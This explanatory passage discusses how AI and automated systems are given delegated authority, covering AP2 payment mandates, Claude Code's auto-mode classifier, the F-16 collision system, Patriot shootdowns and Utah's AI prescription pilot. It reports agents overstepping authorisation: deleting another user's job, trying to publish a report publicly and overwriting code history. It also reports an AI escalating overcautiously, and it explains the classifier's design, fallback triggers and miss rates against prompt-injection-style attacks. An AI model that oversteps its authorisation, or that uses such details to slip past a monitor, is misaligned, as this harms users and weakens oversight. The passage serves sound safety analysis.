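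#### The expert may not know the truth

If the program can only forecast demand, some error is unavoidable. That error hurts the shop equally whether the owner takes the program's advice or lets it decide, provided that she knows nothing the program doesn't. But if she has heard that a music festival has been cancelled, she can adjust a forecast, whereas under full delegation her information goes unused.

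Advice is also better when the program is honest but misjudges its own certainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that gives rain a 60% chance when it is certain to rain and a 40% chance when it is certain not to. A person with no other information can safely let this agent decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, because at any price the agent will do at least as well as the person would alone. But at 90 cents, the agent will refuse a ticket that is sure to win. A person who knew how underconfident the agent was could hear "60%", conclude that rain was certain, and buy the ticket.

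*Confidence and Organizations* (2026) finds that it can make sense to delegate to an extremely overconfident agent, but never to an extremely underconfident one that is also biased on average. An overconfident agent overreacts to its information but at least uses it, while an underconfident one makes so little use of its information that the decision-maker gains almost nothing by giving up control. This result is little help in judging the risk of rare disasters, where one confident mistake can outweigh many good decisions.

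Experts often have to do some work to learn the facts. Ball and Gao study an expert who can choose whether to do that work, and find that if the expert is slightly biased, the decision-maker should cap the expert's choices and also forbid those around the one the expert would make without investigating, so that staying ignorant becomes unattractive. By analogy, a shop could let a purchasing agent order few umbrellas or many, but not the usual 500 unless the agent had checked this year's sales. The comparison is loose, since a program has no tendency to avoid work unless its training has rewarded it for saving time or computing power.

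#### The bias may be unknown

The shop chose its cap knowing that the bias was exactly 0.1, an assumption that Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. When people have to guess, they overestimate how closely an AI's choices match human ones, according to the laboratory study *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025).

Uncertainty about the bias makes full delegation worse even if the average bias stays the same. Suppose the bias is 0.05 with a probability of 90% and 0.55 with a probability of 10%. The average is still 0.1, but the expected loss from full delegation rises from 0.010 to 0.0325 because the loss grows with the square of the bias. The cap at 0.9 lowers it to 0.018. It prevents nearly half the loss when the bias is large, without adding to the loss when the bias is small. When the bias was known, the same cap reduced the loss by only 13%.

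He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, go further and assume that the decision-maker has no idea how likely each level of demand is. She therefore picks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed rules, full delegation is best for any bias up to 0.5 and guarantees a loss of at most the bias squared. At a bias of 0.1, full delegation and the cap at 0.9 both guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, so the cap does not increase the worst-case loss either.

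He and colleagues find that a partly random rule does better than any fixed one. It always allows one low default action, never allows the actions just above it, and beyond that gap allows a range whose limits vary at random. At a bias of 0.5, even a simple random rule cuts the worst loss from 0.25 to 0.19. At 0.1, their formula for the best rule gives an improvement of only about 0.01 per cent, which hardly justifies the added complexity. A more practical result is that a decision-maker who knows only an upper limit on the bias still gets the best guarantee from the rule designed for that limit.

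Limiting the kinds of decision an agent can make also helps when its bias is uncertain. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with hers. But she can reasonably delegate one kind of decision to a considerably misaligned agent if it is accurate enough. They add that an agent's abilities change which decisions come up. A purchasing agent that can also sign contracts will face choices the shop would never have faced otherwise, and its record on umbrella orders is poor evidence of how well it will make them.

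#### Errors may have no limit

In the model, the expert never orders more than 0.1 above demand, but a real program can misplace a decimal point. Suppose a fault makes it order 10,000 umbrellas too many once in 1,000 orders. The error is 10 and the squared loss is 100, which adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the average loss. The total of 0.11 is worse than the loss from ordering 500 umbrellas every season without consulting anyone. With the cap, the program can't order more than 900, so a fault causes a loss of at most 0.81, even if demand is zero, and adds less than 0.001 to the average.

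This is a better argument for capped discretion than the small saving in the original example. Calculating the best cap requires knowing the size of the program's bias, which nobody knows for an AI system, but almost any sensible cap prevents the worst outcomes while leaving the program free in ordinary cases. The cap has to limit whatever causes the damage. A cap on each order, for example, doesn't stop a program from placing fifty orders, and this is one of many difficulties in writing criteria for real systems.

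### Speed and irreversibility

The formula for asking applies only if the human answers soon enough for the answer to be useful. If the clerk is a perfect reviewer but replies so late that $90 of the $100 late fee is already due, asking at p = 0.9 costs 20 + 0.9 × 90 = $101, which is more than either acting or holding back. For decisions that must be made within seconds, such as adjusting a pump during an operation, asking may be useless however good the human's judgement is.

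Urgency also raises d, the loss from doing nothing. If a missed action costs $1,000, as much as a wrong one, the threshold for acting without a reviewer falls from 0.909 to 0.5. If it costs $9,000, the threshold falls to 0.1, so the system should sometimes act on a conclusion that is probably wrong. Fire doors close automatically because leaving them open in a real fire could kill people, while closing them for burnt toast is a small nuisance.

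Reversibility lowers L, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the company can recall a false payment for $50. If it notices every false payment in time, L is $50 and the threshold is 0.33. If it notices only 80% of them, L is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $240 and the threshold is 0.71. The recall is therefore worth much less without a good audit, and an action that can be undone but that nobody reviews should count as irreversible.

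Waiting is also usually easier to reverse than acting. The program can still pay tomorrow, perhaps with better information, so d may be only the loss from a day's delay. This favours waiting before any irreversible step, unless the delay does permanent harm, as it would to a bleeding patient.

When a wrong action is irreversible and very costly, the threshold becomes too high to check. With L at $1 million and d at $100, the program should act only if its probability of being right is above 0.9999. To be reasonably confident that the program is right that often, the company would need about 30,000 similar cases without a single error. Few companies have such a record for their rare, highest-stakes decisions, so a program's score of 0.9999 on one of them does not justify letting it act.

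Horvitz recommends "doing less" when the system is uncertain, so that the user has less to undo. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The invoice program could likewise prepare the payment and schedule it for the next morning, which avoids most of the delay and gives the clerk a night to cancel it.

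## How are preset criteria written, and how do they fail?

The invoice program needed only one criterion, a probability above which it could pay. Most delegations start as an ordinary request and need several. Suppose someone gives this instruction to a shopping agent:

> Buy me two tickets for Saturday's concert if the price drops below $150, any time before Friday.

A friend given that request would guess the missing details or phone to check, but a program needs them beforehand. The $150 could be for one ticket or both, with or without the booking fee. The buyer may not want tickets from a reseller or seats in different rows. The request also doesn't cover what to do if only one ticket is left, or if the organisers move the concert to Sunday.

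### The parts of a delegation

A usable delegation has eight parts. The request includes only some of them, so the last column suggests one reasonable set of answers for the rest.

| Part | What it settles | The ticket request, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the system may act | Two adjacent seats in the lower tier are on sale for less than $300 in total, including fees |
| Permitted actions | What it may do | Buy one pair from the venue or its official resale site, with no insurance or memberships |
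| Limits | What it may never exceed | $300, one purchase, one named card |
| Required evidence | What it must establish first | The seller's final order, showing the date, seats and full price |
| Escalation rule | When it must ask, and what happens if nobody answers | Ask if the view is restricted or the date has changed, and buy nothing without a reply |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | Thursday at 11:59 p.m., venue time |
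| Record | What it keeps for later checking | The instruction, the order and the receipt |
| Revocation | How the person withdraws the permission | A cancel button that also blocks the agent's access to the card |

The trigger and the limit are both prices here. The trigger can be based on a wrong price, such as one from a web page that leaves out the booking fee. The limit, like the cap on the umbrella order, applies to the amount charged to the card, so it still holds when the trigger was wrong.

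Criteria are safer when they list what the system may do, since nobody can list everything it shouldn't do. Utah, for example, lists the drugs whose prescriptions an AI system may renew.

When people write criteria, the part they most easily forget is the evidence required before the system acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. If the criteria had required proof of ownership before deletion, the agent would have had to ask the user.

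### Turning the request into a purchase mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for writing such permissions in a form that shops and card companies can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Version 0.2 covers purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop standards from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a related system contributed by Mastercard.

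According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and confirms it with, for example, a fingerprint. The approval produces two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable items and sellers, and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate sets the amount, the payee, the card and the dates, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both mandates are "open" at this stage because they describe acceptable purchases rather than a particular one. They also name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without it.

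When the agent finds suitable tickets, the merchant signs a description of the order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that exact order and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the items and seller, and the provider of the payment credentials checks the amount and payee. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make these checks. The code must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. It can then escalate by returning an error that brings the user in to approve the purchase directly. After accepting or rejecting the mandates, the merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

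AP2 requires these checks because its design assumes developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or elsewhere hijacks a model. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could still buy the worst seats on the approved list, but it could not get a $3,000 payment through if all the other parties made their checks.

#### What the mandate can't express

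The documentation gives an example in which a user wants two tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A mandate can state the price limit directly, but its standard condition for items is a list of product codes and quantities, so the agent has to translate "close to the main stage" into codes for particular seats. AP2 lets the developer decide how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent lists seats behind a pillar and the user approves the list without noticing, the purchase passes every check. The two standard conditions for an order's contents also can't require adjacent seats, unless the merchant sells each pair as a single item.

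American Express plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistakes, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail if the customer used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". People are likely to use those words when they want an agent to exercise judgement. In October 2026 American Express published a framework for recording a customer's instructions before the agent buys anything, though the framework had no live integrations yet.

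Even a numerical limit can be entered wrongly in a mandate if its units are unclear. AP2's amount condition defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $300 is 30000. Yet the documentation's example for that condition is 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A separate condition for a running budget gives 1000.00 as an example and doesn't mention cents. A developer who entered 30000 there for a $300 budget might authorise $30,000. This is a small flaw in a young standard, but a test purchase just above the limit would be a sensible precaution.

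#### Repeat purchases and cancellation

To stop an agent from placing repeated orders within its price limit, AP2 forbids it to use an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. For permissions meant for repeated use, a budget condition caps total spending, but whoever enforces the cap has to know what the agent has already spent, which is difficult when several companies each see part of the spending. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared record of what the customer authorised, partly to handle running budgets and recurring purchases. The proposal was still a draft open for comment in September 2026.

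Cancellation is the weakest part of the design. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't define a message for telling every merchant that a user has withdrawn one. A signed mandate could therefore still look valid after the user has changed their mind. The protocol relies largely on short expiry times, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. The ticket request needs a mandate that lasts several days, so its buyer would benefit from being able to block the card credential too.

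### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A payment standard can require exact criteria because every purchase has a price, a payee and a date. A coding agent's actions are harder to list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer and uses fixed rules and a second model to decide which commands to allow.

The fixed rules allow a command, require the user's approval or deny it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies every command beginning with "aws", which controls Amazon's cloud services, it can't exempt a harmless one by adding an allow rule. This is inconvenient, but an administrator can predict the result by reading the list. Anthropic says deny rules also apply in every mode, including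 the one in which users bypass permission prompts.

Fixed rules match a command's wording, not its effect. A programmer who is tired of approving test scripts might allow any command that begins with "python". But a Python program can delete files, send them elsewhere or run other programs, so the rule permits almost anything.

Such rules are common, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules like the one for Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything. If they are shares of those who wrote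 a rule, about half did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission prompts bypassed.

The figures come from a company arguing for a replacement product, and a broad rule isn't proof of harm. But they do show how criteria loosen over time, because each "don't ask again" saves a few seconds right away, while nobody notices the added risk until something goes wrong.

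#### How the classifier decides

The replacement, auto mode, ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary programs but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Reading files and editing those in the project need no further check, because programmers can review and undo the edits. A second model, the classifier, checks nearly every other action before it runs.

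The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to classify a bad command as safe, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly.

The system compares each command with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending private data outside, disabling logs and changing shared systems. It then looks for an exception and considers whether the user authorised the action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass, with written reasoning, rechecks only the commands the first pass flagged.

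If the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and tries a safer route, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The classifier should never approve certain listed actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In Anthropic's original tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, and adding the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the second pass also let through more dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, which now misses 7% of synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down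 from 12%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A deny rule would have blocked that command, but only if someone had thought to write the rule in advance.

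Each method covers a weakness of the other, so it makes sense to use fixed rules for whatever must never happen and a model's judgement for the rest. Anthropic gives companies similar advice. A developer's personal exception can override some of the company's instructions to the classifier, but not a deny rule in the company's central settings, which applies before the classifier sees the command.

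### When a human is too slow

Unlike a coding agent, a fighter aircraft heading for the ground can't stop and wait for its user. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014, after decades in which pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, such crashes had caused about a quarter of the aircraft's losses and three-quarters of its pilot deaths.

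The F-16's existing warnings could help a distracted pilot who heard them in time, but not one who had fainted in a hard turn, and a disoriented pilot might pull the wrong way. Warning pilots earlier would have given them more time to respond, but the alarms would also have gone off during deliberate low flying, and pilots ignore or switch off alarms that are usually wrong.

The automatic system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an escape manoeuvre, rolling upright and climbing hard. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would pass too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

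The engineers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore acts only about a second and a half before recovery becomes impossible, when an alert pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so already. In the terms of the invoice example, waiting does almost no harm until then, while the probability that the pilot needs help keeps rising. By the time the system acts, a wrong action is unlikely and would only briefly interrupt the pilot, while failing to act when needed would probably kill the pilot.

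In 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system pulled it up before the student could. Lockheed Martin has credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and the numbers may have risen since. That is a strong record, but the task has unusually favourable conditions. Pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground, its position is known in advance, and the manoeuvre lasts seconds.

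### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, also exists because humans can react too slowly. But its criteria had to distinguish enemies from friends, which is much harder than locating the ground. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

#### The British Tornado

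On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery identified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, examined the criteria behind that identification. The criteria were based on how an object flew, and the manufacturer had made them broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending towards its base and the battery could meet them.

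The battery also sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery couldn't try a second, simpler identification code because it had not loaded the codes. It was also operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew had no direct access to the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

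The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired the missile under rules that allowed them to defend themselves. They were fully trained, but their training covered recognising generic threats, not identifying false alarms. According to the board, if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The crew could not know that, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. The crew made the final decision, but almost all their information came from the system that had made the mistake.

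#### The American Hornet

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala. A US Central Command investigation found that the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former US defence official Paul Scharre, a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic firing mode, that order removed the last obstacle to firing, and the battery launched without a separate command. The time this crew had to decide is less well established than the minute available to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

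The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot's performance criticised a largely automatic operating procedure in which crews were trained to trust the software. It noted that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If its criteria had misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, there would still have been about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so friendly aircraft would have caused nearly a third of the alarms. Criteria can look extremely accurate in tests and still be unsafe to act on when almost everything they are applied to is harmless.

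### Five ways for criteria to fail

#### Criteria that are too broad

The rule for commands beginning with "python" and the generic description of anti-radiation missiles both covered far more than their writers needed. The best way to find this fault is to run the criteria on ordinary cases before they can trigger any action. If Patriot's operators had fed it recorded flights of friendly aircraft approaching their bases, the error it made with the descending Tornado might have shown up as a false alarm in a test report. Testing only on real threats can't reveal the fault, because criteria that are too broad still catch real threats.

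#### Criteria met for the wrong reason

A criterion usually stands in for something the system can't observe directly. A fall in a ticket's price is meant to indicate a bargain, but the price may have fallen because a pillar blocks the view. The classifier made this kind of mistake when it treated "clean up the PR" as consent. Stricter thresholds often don't help, because a seat behind a pillar may be cheaper than any real bargain. A different kind of evidence, such as the seating plan, does help. The problem gets worse if a seller can learn the trigger and design an offer to meet it. AP2 offers some protection by putting the price limit in the payment mandate, which doesn't have to be sent to the merchant.

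#### Faulty inputs

Good criteria can't correct a false missile track or a wrong price. Missing data is especially dangerous because a program may treat it as an answer. The Tornado's lack of response was consistent with an enemy missile, but also with a broken transponder. A shopping agent might read a blank booking fee as a fee of zero. The criteria should specify what counts as missing data and what the system does when it finds some. A second source of evidence helps only if it can fail independently of the first, so a second Patriot screen showing the same false track would not have helped.

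#### Changed circumstances

Some criteria are reasonable when written but fail when circumstances change. A programmer who allows all Python commands while watching the screen takes a modest risk, but the same rule is dangerous once the agent works unattended overnight. Auto mode sets such rules aside for this reason. An expiry date forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change, though it helps little if people renew permissions without reading them. People can also name the assumptions behind a permission and have it end early if one no longer holds, as the ticket buyer did with the date of the concert.

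#### Cases nobody foresaw

An agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier stopped it. A list of forbidden commands might not have, because its writer would have had to anticipate that particular site. Criteria can't list every case, but they can specify what happens when none of them applies. AP2 rejects a purchase that carries an unknown condition, which is a good default for shopping because the buyer only misses the purchase. Doing nothing would be a bad default for an F-16 heading for the ground, because the plane could crash before its pilot responded.

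## How can a system be given authority in stages?

One way to test criteria safely is to require human approval for every action at first, and to relax supervision only as the system builds a good record. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, interviews patients and decides whether to renew their medication. The Utah Department of Commerce described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in such decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

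The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, set a 12-month period in which the state would not enforce the licensing rules that normally stop software from authorising a renewal, provided that Doctronic followed an agreed procedure.

### The consultation

The patient first acknowledges a notice explaining that they are dealing with an AI, how the company will use their data, and where to complain. They prove their identity through an outside service and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The system checks that the names match, then looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

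The AI then interviews the patient. For a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, it confirms the dose and what the drug is for, and asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has noticed side effects, such as a cough. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses, current symptoms, and whether the patient has had the blood tests needed with the drug. Using a fixed list of questions should make patients less likely to leave out important symptoms, as people did in the Oxford study, but it can't detect wrong answers.

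If the answers fit medical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The patient can ask for a human at any point.

The signed list has 192 entries, ranging from vitamin D and ibuprofen to antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots. It contains no controlled substances, the legal category that covers most drugs with a risk of abuse. The pilot also leaves out injections, ADHD drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

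Unlike the list, the escalation rule is imprecise. The AI must escalate when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug, or when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement doesn't state those thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether the AI would escalate to a physician if a patient on a clot-preventing drug mentioned a nosebleed.

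### The three phases

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | When a physician reviews the renewal | What an objection can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Always, before it reaches the pharmacy | Stops the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Always, but afterwards | Corrects it, perhaps after the patient has taken the drug |
| 3 | All later patients | In 5–10% of cases, checked monthly | Corrects it, if it is in the sample |

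On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, phase 1 is level 5, because the system acts only after a human approves. Phase 2 is level 7, and phase 3 is close to level 8 for the renewals that nobody samples.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that physicians in the pilot were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the office approves. The January report was wrong about the agreement as signed, but it describes the current rule fairly well.

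The change matters a great deal for the rarer drugs. Only five of the 192 entries are in the class that prevents blood clots. Without the change, if patients had requested every drug equally often, the AI could have started renewing these prescriptions without prior review after physicians had reviewed only six or seven of them. If the state's groups match the list's nine classes, physicians will have to review 2,250 prescriptions, 250 for each class, before the whole list reaches phase 2.

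### The first results

The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, citing the state's data sheet, reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest were overcautious. For every 100 cases, that is roughly:

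| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information first) |
| AI escalated | 19 | 9 (escalation was unnecessary) |

Someone could quote the agreement rate as 91%, 69% or, across all cases, 85%. The 99.2% figure in press coverage comes from an earlier study by the company, which compared the AI's treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals.

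Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small and reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Doctronic has an obvious interest in the result. TechTarget gives only percentages, with no number of cases. The number matters because even 164 agreements in 180 renewals (91%) would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 95%. Officials reported in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that they had started an independent evaluation.

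Six disagreements in 100 cases do little harm in phase 1, because the physician can get the missing laboratory result before the prescription goes out. In phase 2, the same rate would mean that about 60 of every 1,000 renewals reached the pharmacy before a physician who wanted more information had seen them. Most of those patients would probably be fine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report after about three months, rates the risk in the reported disagreements from none to "minor-to-moderate". It mentions no serious safety incidents, although an outside team had found weaknesses that could be exploited by deliberately misleading the system.

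### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a run of 250 good cases may be luck. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1.2%

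The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so for 1,000 cases it is 0.3%. A clean record in the first two phases would lower the limit to about 0.24%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would still include about 240 serious errors.

The limit is much higher for a group with few cases. Seven error-free renewals of clot-preventing drugs are compatible with an error rate of 35%, so the original rule could have given the AI authority over these drugs on almost no evidence. Under the new rule, each group needs enough cases to bring its own limit down to 1.2%.

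These limits also depend on the reviewers catching every serious error. If they catch only half, 250 clean reviews are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%. If they catch 13.6%, like the weak clerk in the invoice example, the true rate could be nearly 9%. The limits also apply to later patients only if they resemble the early ones, who chose to try an AI service and may be healthier or more comfortable with technology.

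### Agreement is not a good outcome

Even perfect agreement would not show whether the patients did well, because physicians judged the renewals from information that the AI had gathered. If the interview missed that a patient on a clot-preventing drug had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the AI and the physician would make the same mistake. Reviewers in the Nigerian study who had only the notes faced the same problem.

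The state's presentation also reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible because we shouldn't expect an AI to match a physician more closely than another physician would. But it makes ordinary practice the standard, and renewals are often hasty.

An outcome study would compare patients who used the service with similar patients who did not, and count missed doses, side effects and hospital visits over several months. Some of the benefit could come from speed, because a patient who waits three weeks for an appointment may run out of tablets. The state planned to track adherence and safety outcomes, but acknowledged in its three-month report that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and had scheduled most of these measures for later phases.

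### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called in a letter for the immediate suspension of the pilot pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects, or have stayed on an outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May.

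The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

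The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because phase 1 keeps a physician in charge of each renewal, but it does little to address the board's main argument, which applies fully only in phase 2. If a renewal needs a physician's judgement, a successful phase 1 shows that the AI can prepare the case well, and the state could reasonably leave it in that role.

Two weeks later the state addressed the argument more directly in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum pointed out that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, and that a Utah pharmacist may already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. It also conceded the weakness of this comparison, since a local pharmacist may know the patient and a full medical record is most useful in long-term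 treatment.

### The May proposals

The memorandum described three ways to deal with missing records. The state could require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing anything. It could require the company only to recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient declined, or it could change nothing. The office chose the second option, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people who most need the service.

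The office also argued that records would add little safety because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and statins, since the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. The office's reasoning would have better supported a stricter rule on records for drugs whose safety depends on recent tests, and a recommendation for drugs such as allergy tablets.

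The office wanted Doctronic to delete a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying its cap on damages, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, to claims about renewals. Every renewal has a physician's name on it. If that physician is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient, the signed agreement protects them from state enforcement of several professional-conduct rules. Injured patients can still sue, but the name on the prescription may suggest more personal responsibility than the physician has.

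The proposals about particular drugs are the most useful, because they replace vague complexity thresholds with conditions that someone can check:

- **Flecainide**, a heart-rhythm drug, should come off the list, along with others of its type.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions before every refill about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, interacting painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" should go to a physician. Patients should also see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file.
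- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should never get an automatic renewal for a short course. Long-term prednisone should require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood-pressure drug, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, leaving 190 on the list. Its presentation to the board also listed changes to the pilot, including better record requirements, clearer liability terms and third-party checks of the company's data.

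### Where the pilot stands

According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase 1 in August 2026, seven months after it was announced. A physician still had to approve every prescription renewal, so early headlines about an AI prescribing without doctors were premature. The original term ends in October 2026, and the office says that any extension is not automatic and that it would have to decide on one. The wider programme is growing, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic's.

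### Moving forward and moving back

A count of 250 determines how much evidence the state has, but doesn't set a standard for the results. Doctronic's signed agreement lists what the state will measure, including the AI's approval rate and its agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark for either. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would not meet either requirement.

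A high pass mark can be the wrong remedy, though. If physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time on these cases, another physician would fail Legion's test too. Disagreeing over whether to request one more laboratory result also matters less than missing a sign of bleeding. The rule for Utah's care-pathway pilots, in which an AI also recommends new treatment, is better designed. It requires at least 95% agreement and no cases where the AI missed a condition that should have stopped it. Reviewers who don't work for the company should make those judgements, separately for each group of drugs.

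The AI's approval rate is a poor reason to give it more authority, because a company can raise that rate by escalating fewer cases. The escalations it drops may be the ones that protected patients.

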